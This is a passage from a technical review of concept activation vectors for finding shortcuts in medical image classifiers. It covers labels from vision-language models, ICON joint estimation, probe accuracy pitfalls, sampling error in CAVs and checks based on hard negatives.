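| Top sentences related to support devices | 13 | 44 |

The AUROC fell only slightly, but the top sentences changed almost completely. The biased network had an AUROC of 0.81 on a test set with the same bias as the training data, so that score did not reveal the bias. The share of relevant sentences changed little for the other diagnoses.

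The 13 device sentences for the ordinary network are harder to interpret. Nicolson and colleagues say that unexpected sentences may appear because the classifier uses the feature, because the map $h$ is inaccurate, or because the gradient is noisy.

Word associations are another possible source. Captions that mention a pacemaker may often mention an enlarged heart too, so the embedding of "pacemaker" could partly represent heart size. In the MIMIC-CXR test, both classifiers received the same sentences from the same vision-language model, so these associations alone are unlikely to explain the rise from 13 to 44. They matter more when an analyst tests a single classifier.

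An analyst can check for this problem with a small set of labelled radiographs from patients without a pacemaker, by comparing the "pacemaker" scores of enlarged and normal hearts. If the enlarged hearts score higher, the vector encodes something besides the device. This test needs far fewer images than fitting a good CAV.

The sign of the derivative can also be misleading. Every sentence's embedding is the average embedding plus a deviation from it, and because $h$ is linear, the average adds the same amount to every derivative. This leaves the ranking unchanged but can make a negative derivative positive. Subtracting the vector for a neutral phrase such as "chest radiograph" from each embedding reduces this effect.

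### Labels from a vision-language model

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* uses real images and labels them with a vision-language model. It studies large multimodal models, which take images and text and answer in text. The main task was to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant in the Diverse Dermatology Images dataset, and a smaller experiment used CheXpert. The researchers tested two versions of OpenFlamingo, an openly available model, because the method needs gradients that commercial services don't provide.

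The labelling model, OpenCLIP, embeds each image and each word in a vocabulary, which can contain the 20,000 most common English words plus dermatological terms. The cosine similarity $y_{ik}$ between the embeddings of image $i$ and word $k$ is the image's label for that word, and it is continuous rather than binary.

The researchers then give OpenFlamingo each image with a fixed prompt and record one layer's activation at the end of the prompt. If $A$ is the table of activations, with one row per image, and $y_k$ is the column of labels for word $k$, a ridge regression finds the vector for that word:

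$$w_k = \arg\min_w \|Aw - y_k\|^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2$$

The penalty $\lambda$ is needed because there are thousands of activation values and only hundreds of images. The solution is $(A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top y_k$. Only $y_k$ changes from word to word, so going from 500 words to 20,000 added only 8 seconds to a run of 60 to 90 seconds.

Rescaling $w_k$ to length 1 gives the CAV $v_k$. The sensitivity is the average directional derivative over all $N$ images:

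$$\psi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla S(a_i) \cdot v_k$$

Here $S$ is the log-probability of the answer "malignant", divided by the number of tokens in the word. Unlike a TCAV score, $\psi_k$ reflects the size of each derivative as well as its sign.

The researchers repeat the procedure on resampled image sets and use a t-test to check if the average sensitivity differs from zero. With 20,000 words, the threshold is $p < 0.0000025$. However, more resamples lower the p-value without adding images, so a small, stable error can pass the test. Distractors can also change the direction of the vectors, as in the regression that predicts stain intensity.

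The researchers also trained OpenFlamingo on simple shapes, where they could measure how much each feature affected the answer. Sensitivity correlated with the measured effects (0.53 over eight pairs of features), but the method failed on both pairs involving position. For two other pairs, the expected words were not significant, and they replaced them with words from the top of the ranking, such as "loops" for empty shapes. This may make the result look somewhat better than it would with words chosen in advance.

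In a harder test, one feature was associated with the negative label in training but with the positive label in the images used for the analysis. The sensitivity had the correct sign in 92% of runs, compared with 18% for correlating OpenCLIP's labels with the model's outputs.

### Checking the reported shortcuts

Adding solved examples to the prompt made the smaller OpenFlamingo model better on darker skin and worse on lighter skin. The researchers ranked concepts for both skin groups, with and without the examples, to look for a reason. "Tattoo" or "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin) significantly raised the malignancy score in every case except lighter skin with examples. The photographs that matched these words best showed blue or purple surgical ink.

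To test this, they generated pictures of plain skin and added four purple dots to each. The dots raised the malignancy score in the same three cases but not in the fourth, as the ranking predicted. Since the skin was the same with and without dots, this is good evidence that the dots caused the change. But purple dots on plain skin may themselves look like lesions. Repeating the test with dots of other colours, or with ink beside real moles, would show whether the model reacts to ink specifically.

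For the larger model, "neck", "collar", "teeth" and "hair" lowered the malignancy score. The photographs that best matched "hair" mostly showed scalps. Generated pictures of faces and scalps also received lower scores than those of plain skin. The paper suggests that the model could therefore underestimate the risk of lesions in these places. However, the generated skin contained no lesions, so the test shows that the background affects the score but not how much it would affect the diagnosis of a real melanoma.

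The paper reports no such test for the "wiring" concept in CheXpert. The researchers chose the example radiographs by their OpenCLIP labels, so the examples show what the labels capture, which could differ from what the fitted CAV captures. Ranking new radiographs by their artifact score would show what the CAV captures.

### Labels that depend on the diagnosis

A labelling model sees the whole image, so it may infer the artifact from the disease. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a pacemaker and that half the patients are ill, both with and without the device. With correct labels, the difference of means is $p$, the effect of the pacemaker. Now suppose the labelling model finds every pacemaker but also reports one in 20% of the ill patients who have none:

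| | Labelled "pacemaker" | Labelled "no pacemaker" |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 190 | 810 |
| With a pacemaker | 53% | 0% |
| Ill | 74% | 44% |

The difference of means becomes $0.53\,p + 0.29\,q$, where $q$ is the difference between ill and healthy patients. If $p$ and $q$ are perpendicular and equally long, the CAV points 29° away from $p$. These labelling errors rotate the vector because they depend on the diagnosis, unlike the random errors described earlier.

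A person can detect labeling errors that vary with diagnosis by checking a random sample of images within each diagnosis and comparing the rates of false labels. Editing images also helps. If removing the pacemaker from a radiograph hardly changes the pacemaker label, the label depends on something else.

### Separate and joint estimation

Correlated concepts can cause false alarms even when the labels are correct. Suppose a layer has two units, one for a microscope frame and one for a timestamp, and only the frame affects the output. The two labels, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, have a correlation of 0.8. An analyst who considers only the timestamp finds that the activation changes by $(0.8,\ 1)$ when the timestamp label rises by 1, because frames become more common too. The output's gradient is $(1,\ 0)$, so the directional derivative is 0.8, even though the timestamp has no effect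 on the output.

Regressing the activations on both labels together estimates what each label adds while the other stays fixed. This gives $(1,\ 0)$ for the frame and $(0,\ 1)$ for the timestamp, so the derivative along the timestamp direction is zero. Leaving out one of the labels creates the omitted-variable problem, which is one cause of the entanglement between rulers and dark corners described earlier.

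With dozens of correlated concepts and few images, such a regression becomes unstable. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, propose a more stable method. ICON (for "independent canonical concepts") measures how much of a layer's variance each concept explains, given the other concepts and the diagnosis. It works as follows:

1. Put the labels for all concepts and the diagnosis into a table $C$ and the activations into a table $H$. Rescale every column to mean 0 and variance 1.
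2. Find weights $u$ and $v$, each of length 1, that maximise the covariance between $Hu$ and $Cv$. This is partial least squares. $Cv$ is a blend of concepts, and $u$ is in effect the CAV for that blend.
3. Subtract from each table what its own half of the pair accounts for, then look for the next pair. Stop when a new pair explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables.
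4. For each pair, calculate the share of the layer's variance that lies along $Hu$ and that the concepts can explain.
5. Order the concepts by their squared weights in $v$. Predict $Hu$ from the first concept alone, then add the others one at a time. Each concept gets credit for the extra variance it explains.
6. Add up each concept's credit over all pairs. The remaining variance is the unexplained share.

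Step 5 gives any variance that two concepts share to the one with the larger weight. To see the effect, let the output in the example be the frame label plus independent variation of variance 1 from the lesion. The frame then accounts for half of the output's variance. Different ways of dividing the credit give different results:

| | Frame | Timestamp |
|---|---|---|
| Each concept on its own | 0.50 | 0.32 |
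| Only what each adds to the other | 0.18 | 0 |
| Average over both orders (Shapley value) | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| ICON | 0.50 | 0 |

ICON gives the correct answer here, but its rule is less suitable when the network uses both concepts. Suppose the timestamp affects the output 80% as strongly as the frame, and the two together explain 73% of the variance. ICON then credits the frame with 67% and the timestamp with 6%. Their weights in step 2 are nearly equal, so in a small sample the order could reverse, and the timestamp would get 64% and the frame 9%. Rane and colleagues describe the rule as a convention for reducing false alarms, since the data can't determine which concept should get credit for the variance they share.

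### Tests on simulated and medical images

Rane and colleagues first used ToyBrains, a program that draws simple pictures with known causes. Of 100 concepts, 15 affected the picture and the other 85 had no influence, though many of these were correlated with one that did. The researchers trained 90 networks and compared each method's division of credit with the true one. An error of 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means none:

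| | Second-to-last hidden layer | Last hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICON | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Best of seven other methods | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.14 |

One of the other methods was the linear probe, which scores a concept by how well a linear model predicts it from the activations. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the probe's scores for irrelevant concepts increased by a factor of 8 to 12, while ICON's increased by a factor of at most 1.2. ICON's error levelled off at about 250 labelled images. However, the concepts that affected the images were independent of one another, so this test doesn't cover a network that uses two correlated concepts.

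The researchers next trained ten VGG16 networks on ISIC 2019, inserting a microscope frame into a different share of the melanomas for each network, from 0 to 90%. At the output, the share of explained variance that ICON attributed to the frame rose from about 0 to 43%. In every hidden layer, though, the artifacts and diagnoses together explained only about 20% of the variance or less.

They then analysed the network trained without frames, using images in which the correlation between frames and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the frame less than 1% in the last two layers, while the probe gave it up to 12%. In a similar test with a timestamp that was absent from the network's training images, ICON again stayed below 1%. The difference-of-means CAV gave about 9%, and the classifier-based CAV varied between 0.5% and 11%.

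Rane and colleagues count every score above zero in these tests as an error, because a network can't learn to rely on an artifact it has never seen. But an unseen artifact can still change the network's prediction, for example if the artifact is dark and the network treats dark areas as a sign of melanoma. Some of the sensitivity measured with CAVs may therefore be real. Inserting the artifact and measuring the change in the prediction would show whether it is. ICON detected the learned frames on images where the correlation with melanoma was only 0.30. The tests at higher correlations used artifacts that the networks had not learned, so they don't show whether ICON would still detect a real shortcut at those correlations.

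A more realistic test used 30 concepts and two networks for brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. One network recognised binge drinkers with 60% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to the patient's sex. When the researchers trained the network on a sample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell to 53%, which supports ICON's attribution.

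The other network estimated age, with an average error of 2.9 years. ICON attributed 77% of the network's output to age and left about 22% unexplained, while the probe also ranked employment status and sex highly. The researchers tested whether each of eight other concepts was linked to the output after accounting for age and the other seven. They found a link for three, the same three that ICON ranked highest after age. The largest share ICON gave any of them was 0.4%, for the date of the scan.

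### What joint estimation cannot separate

If a concept is missing from the list, ICON can attribute its effect to a correlated concept. If the analyst in the earlier example has no labels for frames, ICON attributes 32% of the output's variance to the timestamp, which the network doesn't use. The unexplained share rises from 50% to 68%, but this doesn't show which concept is missing. A large unexplained share can also mean that the network encodes a listed concept in a way that a linear method can't capture.

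If frames and timestamps always occur together, their labels are identical and no method can separate their effects from those images alone. The analyst needs images that show one artifact without the other, which may mean inserting one of them. At a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each concept's effect in an ordinary regression is still 3.2 times what it would be for uncorrelated concepts, but more images reduce it.

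Joint estimation also depends on accurate labels, a particular concern when another model assigns them. Suppose the network uses only the frame, but half of the variance in the frame labels is random error, while the timestamp labels are correct. With both labels rescaled to variance 1, a joint regression of the output gives the timestamp a coefficient of 0.59 and the frame 0.37. The timestamp gets the larger coefficient because it predicts the presence of a frame better than the noisy frame label does.

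Visual concept ranking also uses thousands of words, far more than the 100 concepts in the largest ICON test. A practical combination would be to use the automatic labels to find a few dozen suspect concepts, have people label several hundred images for these, and then estimate the concepts jointly.

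## Probes trained without the concept: why high accuracy does not validate a direction

Researchers often judge a CAV by how well its linear classifier, or probe, recognises the concept in new images. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) tested this practice by training probes on images that didn't contain the concept, and they were nearly as accurate as ordinary probes.

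The images were everyday photographs, not medical images, from Broden, a collection that also supplies outlines of the objects in them. The 148 concepts were objects such as cars, dogs and buildings.

### Training a horse probe without horses

The researchers used activations from a late layer of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. They followed the same four steps for every concept, shown here for "horse":

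1. Fit a probe to 50 photographs with a horse and 50 without.
2. Apply it to more photographs without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as showing one.
3. Fit a second probe that separates these false positives from the original 50 photographs without horses.
4. Test both probes on 100 new photographs with a horse and 100 without.

Across all concepts, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the second probes 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two directions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, or an angle of 52°. For comparison, the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44.

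Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on features that merely accompany the concept, such as the pasture around a horse. The 74% accuracy shows that a probe can do well without training on a single example of the concept. The similarity of 0.62 is weaker evidence, because the first probe's scores determined which images the second probe was trained on.

For example, suppose a layer has two units with independent and equally large noise, and a ruler adds $(1, 0)$ to the activation. With enough images, the first probe points exactly along $(1, 0)$. Its false positives are photographs without rulers in which the first unit happens to be high and the second is no different from usual. A second probe trained to separate these from other ruler-free photographs therefore also points along $(1, 0)$. The two probes have a similarity of 1 and nearly the same accuracy,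 even though the first represents the ruler perfectly.

The pictures are better evidence that context matters. The false positives for "car" included roads and buildings, and those for "building" suggested that the sky was important. The researchers also generated images that matched each CAV as closely as possible. The image for "car" contained road and vegetation, which became much less prominent when the researchers subtracted the CAV's component along the second direction. This subtraction is risky as a general repair because, in the ruler example, it would delete the whole CAV.

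The CAVs were still somewhat informative. When the researchers computed TCAV scores for "dog" across the 1,000 ImageNet classes, every type of CAV they tried gave scores of about 0.7 for dog breeds and close to 0.5 for most other classes.

The argument about accuracy applies to clinical artifacts too, because a probe for rulers can succeed by detecting whatever tends to appear with rulers. The figures of 74% and 0.62 don't carry over, because everyday scenes have varied, informative backgrounds, whereas most skin photographs show a lesion surrounded by skin. Some artifacts are also so easy to detect that the experiment would be hard to repeat. The plaster CAVs of Pahde and colleagues ranked test images almost perfectly, which would leave few false positives for training a second probe. Their pacemaker CAV from an early layer would leave many, but a person would have to inspect them first,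 because some could show real pacemakers that the annotators missed. The second probe's training set would then contain the concept.

### Why training accuracy says nothing

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues were right to report accuracy on new images, because all 148 ordinary probes were 100% accurate on the training images and would have been with almost any labels.

Take 100 images and a layer with 512 units. A probe separates the images perfectly if it has weights $w$ and an offset $b$ such that

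$$w \cdot a_i + b = y_i \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 100$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for images with the artifact and −1 for images without it. These are 100 equations with 513 unknowns. They have a solution for every choice of labels if the points are in general position, which here means that no activation is a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to 1. Real activations with some noise in every unit almost always meet this condition.

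In two dimensions, a line can separate three points under any labelling, as long as they don't all lie on one line. With four points at the corners of a square, no line can separate one diagonal pair from the other. In 512 dimensions, the guarantee extends to 513 points. With more points, some labellings can't be separated, but by Thomas Cover's counting theorem a random labelling still has at least a 50% chance of being separable up to 1,026 points.

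If an analyst shuffled the labels of 50 ruler photographs and 50 others, a probe trained on them could still reach 100% accuracy on the training set. Its accuracy on new images would be about 50%.

As noted in the timestamp section, many planes can separate the sets this well, and the penalty largely determines which one defines the CAV. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used logistic regression without a penalty. When the sets are this separable, its weights grow without limit, so only their direction is meaningful, and that direction depends on the algorithm that fits the probe. Stochastic gradient descent approaches the plane with the widest margin, as an SVM does, while Adam, another common algorithm, gave noticeably different weights.

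### The error left by 20 or 200 artifact images

A difference-of-means CAV doesn't have this ambiguity, but it still depends on which images the analyst happened to collect. Averaging $n$ independent images divides the covariance of their noise by $n$, and the errors of two independent means add up. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, give the resulting covariance of the CAV:

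$$\text{Cov}(v) = \frac{S_1}{n_1} + \frac{S_0}{n_0}$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_0$ are the covariance matrices of the artifact set and the comparison set, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of images. If each of $d$ units has noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the typical length of the error is

$$\sigma\sqrt{d\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_0}\right)}$$

Suppose the layer has 512 independent units and the artifact's pattern has length $2\sigma$. A probe along the exact pattern would be 84% accurate on a balanced test set. CAVs estimated from real samples do worse:

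| Artifact images | Comparison images | Length of the error | Angle to the pattern | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | $7.2\sigma$ | 74° | 61% |
| 20 | 2,000 | $5.1\sigma$ | 69° | 64% |
| 200 | 200 | $2.3\sigma$ | 49° | 75% |
| 200 | 2,000 | $1.7\sigma$ | 40° | 78% |

With 20 artifact images, the error is more than twice as long as the pattern itself, and a hundred times as many comparison images hardly help. Ten times as many images in both sets reduce the error by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. (In a real layer, some units vary much more than others and many vary together, so the error would be concentrated in fewer directions.)

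Accuracy on new images falls when the probe's training sets are too small, so it helps detect that problem. It is not a reliable way to detect a confound, because the new images usually come from the same collection and contain the same confound.

### Variation between comparison samples

Analysts often draw the comparison images at random from a large pool, and each draw gives a slightly different CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied this variation while keeping the concept images fixed. They proved that for logistic regression, under mild conditions, the sum of the variances of the CAV's entries falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of comparison images. CAVs computed with SVMs or the difference of means behave similarly. Experiments on images, tables and text, with 10 to 300 comparison examples, matched the theory.

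This measure leaves out the error from the concept images because they stay the same. In the case with 20 artifact images and 2,000 comparison images, redrawing only the comparison images would give CAVs with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 to each other, but all of them would still be about 69° from the artifact's pattern.

Splitting the artifact images as well gives a less misleading result. The analyst divides both sets into halves, keeping all of a patient's images in the same half, then fits a CAV on each half and compares the two. With the same 2,000 comparison images, the expected similarity is about 0.07 for 20 artifact images in total and 0.42 for 200. High similarity still doesn't rule out a confound, because a confound shared by both halves makes their CAVs more similar.

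A stable CAV doesn't guarantee a stable TCAV score. If the directional derivative for an image is close to zero, a tiny change in the CAV can reverse the derivative's sign and change whether the image counts towards the score. Wenkmann and Garreau found that in most of their settings the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as they added comparison images. For correcting a model, they recommend computing one CAV from as many comparison images as possible, but for TCAV they recommend computing several CAVs from smaller samples and averaging their scores.

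Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, disagree with the second recommendation. They also treat the CAV as a random vector, but they count the concept images as a random sample too. Their remedy is to replace each yes-or-no vote with a graded one. In one version, an image contributes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{S_k(x)}{\tau(x)}\right), \qquad \tau(x)^2 = \nabla h_k^\top\, \text{Cov}(v)\, \nabla h_k$$

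where $S_k(x)$ is the directional derivative, $\tau(x)$ is its standard error due to the uncertain CAV, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Under a Gaussian model with no prior preference for either sign, this is the probability that the true derivative is positive. The first section noted that derivatives of 0.34 and 0.0001 count equally in an ordinary TCAV score. With a standard error of 0.2, they would now contribute 0.96 and 0.50.

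Splitting a fixed number of images among several CAVs makes each CAV noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. If, for one image, the true derivative is twice its standard error when a single CAV uses all the data, that CAV gives the correct sign 98% of the time. With the data divided among five CAVs, each gives the correct sign only 81% of the time, so the expected average vote is 0.81. Averaging makes the score more repeatable but makes a real influence look weaker. The graded vote can match the five-CAV average, with no larger variance, while fitting only one CAV.

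### Averaging a hundred CAVs

Medical studies sometimes average the CAVs themselves. In *Translating theory into practice*, Lucieri, Dengel and Ahmed (2023) examined whether explanations of medical classifiers leak information about the training data. For each concept in skin and retinal images, they computed 100 CAVs and used the average direction as the final CAV. Each of the 100 used a different random selection of images to keep the two sets equal in size. The medical concepts were clinical signs, but the same procedure could be used for artifacts.

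To see what the average removes, write the CAV from the $k$th draw of comparison images as

$$v_k = p + (r_1 - r_0)\,q + e_A + e_k$$

The first two terms are the artifact's pattern and the confound, as in the set-composition formula used for the plasters. The error $e_A$ comes from the artifact images and is the same in every draw. Only $e_k$, the error from the comparison images, changes between draws and shrinks with averaging.

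Take the CheXpert subset from the pacemaker section, where the disease term was $0.81\,q$. Let $p$ and $q$ both have length $2\sigma$, and use 20 device images and 20 new comparison images for each CAV. The four parts then have these typical lengths:

| | One CAV | Average of 100 CAVs |
|---|---|---|
| Device, $p$ | $2\sigma$ | $2\sigma$ |
| Disease, $0.81\,q$ | $1.6\sigma$ | $1.6\sigma$ |
| Error from the device images | $5.1\sigma$ | $5.1\sigma$ |
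| Error from the comparison images | $5.1\sigma$ | $0.5\sigma$ |

When CAVs are computed as a difference of means, this average is identical to a single CAV fitted with all 2,000 comparison images. Averaging classifier-based CAVs isn't exactly equivalent to one large fit, but it also can't remove the disease component if every draw has the same mix of patients. The random-vector test of Kim and colleagues fails to detect the confound for the same reason.

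Schnoor and colleagues found a related effect in photographs of birds. Many visible attributes are more common in some species than in others, so a CAV fitted on all the birds together partly represents species. As a reference, the researchers used a stratified estimate like the one for medical devices, with species in place of diagnosis. Adding images reduced the variance of every TCAV-type score but slightly increased the error of some graded scores relative to the species-balanced reference. The extra images brought the CAV closer to the confounded direction, and the researchers state that smoothing the votes can't correct this.

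### Hard negatives

A better test uses hard negatives, which are images that share the artifact's usual context but don't contain the artifact. Suppose a pacemaker probe responds to breastbone wires instead of pacemakers, and the wires appear in 80% of radiographs with a pacemaker and 10% of those without. The probe would be 85% accurate on a balanced test set but wrong on every radiograph that has the wires and no pacemaker.

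Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used a related test. They kept the objects in the test images but replaced the backgrounds with random ones, so that the context no longer helped. They also measured how much of each probe's positive evidence fell on the object. The results are averages over five runs, and the accuracy of the ordinary classifier is slightly higher than in the earlier experiment:

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy with new backgrounds | Positive evidence on the object |
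|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Trained on outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Classifier, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Difference of means, pooled | 82.3% | 53.9% | 15.5% |
| Trained on outlines, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

The probes "trained on outlines" learned to predict the object's location in the image. They had the lowest ordinary accuracy and the highest accuracy with new backgrounds, so choosing a probe by ordinary accuracy would have ruled out the ones that depended least on context.

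Some of the drop in accuracy may come from cut edges, as with the pasted plasters. Pasting a car onto a different street would create similar edges but keep the context. If accuracy stayed high on those images, the loss of context would probably explain the drop.

The difference of means did slightly worse than the classifier when the backgrounds were new, and in a separate test its accuracy didn't improve with more training images. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a confound reversed the ranking of the two estimators. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest that the difference of means may suit model correction because it captures everything correlated with the concept. In a medical device, such a correction would risk removing useful information along with the artifact.

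Hard negatives are images that share an artifact's context but lack the artifact. For pacemakers, an archive can supply images of patients from the same hospital with the same diagnosis who have other devices but no pacemaker. No hard negatives exist for a hospital's typical tissue stain if every slide from that hospital has it.

The analyst can also add hard negatives to the comparison set and refit the CAV, but should choose them by their recorded context and not by their artifact score. In the two-unit layer from the timestamp section, $p = (1, 0)$ and the noise in the units has a correlation of 0.8, so clean images that score high along $p$ also tend to have a high value in the second unit. If adding them shifts the comparison mean by $(0.3,\ 0.24)$, the difference of means becomes $(0.7,\ -0.24)$, which is 19° from the pattern $p$.

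### Overlap with an outline

The last column of the table comes from splitting the probe's score among positions in the image. If a layer has $D$ values at each of $P$ positions, position $j$ contributes

$$\phi_j = \frac{b}{P} + \sum_{d=1}^{D} v_{jd}\,a_{jd}$$

and the contributions add up to the full score, $v \cdot a + b$. The researchers discarded the negative contributions and calculated what share of the rest lay inside the object's outline. If a ruler's positions contribute 3 and the lesion's contribute 1, the share is 75%.

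For the ordinary classifier, the share was 16.1%. Whether that is low depends on the object's size, because a probe with evenly spread evidence would score the object's share of the image area. A score of 16% would be good for a ruler that covers 4% of the photograph but poor for an object that fills half of it. Units in late layers also respond to large regions, so evidence from the object can appear outside its outline.

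The maps can reveal details that are lost in a single number. Probes for "building" often relied on an upper corner of the photograph, possibly as a sign of sky, and the other visualisations didn't make this obvious. Pooling over positions made this reliance much less common. A similar map for a pacemaker CAV could show whether it depends on a text marker in the corner of the radiograph.

Overlap with a hand-drawn outline is a useful measure for plasters, which have clear edges, but not for a brightness shift, where the outline would contain the whole image and every CAV would score 100%. Even for plasters, high overlap only confirms the location. If all the plasters in the artifact set are blue, a CAV for "blue" could score as well as a CAV for plasters.

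### Moving or altering the image

If a change to an image leaves the artifact in place, the artifact score should hardly change. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues flipped images horizontally, removed their colour, added noise and replaced their backgrounds. For a CAV $v$ of length 1 and a change $\Delta a$ in the activation, they define robustness as

$$R = 1 - \text{average of } \frac{|v \cdot \Delta a|}{\|\Delta a\|}$$

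A value of 1 means the alteration never affects the score. The ordinary classifier reached 0.99 for flipping, 0.98 for noise and for removing colour, and 0.94 for new backgrounds. The probes trained on outlines reached 0.99 for all four.

These values look better than they are because almost any two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. A random direction, which represents no concept, would have an expected robustness of about 0.96 in 512 dimensions and over 0.99 in 100,352. The comparison between methods and the lower value for new backgrounds are still useful. For a single CAV, it would be more informative to divide the change in score by the average gap in score between images with and without the artifact. If the gap is 3 and flipping changes the score by 0.3, flipping has a tenth of the artifact's effect.

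The check suits rulers, because flipping or rotating a photograph doesn't remove the ruler. But flipping also preserves lesion size and the clinic's lighting, so a ruler CAV that partly represented either could still pass. Shifting or cropping doesn't suit dark corners, because it can move them out of the picture, and a good CAV should then give a lower score.
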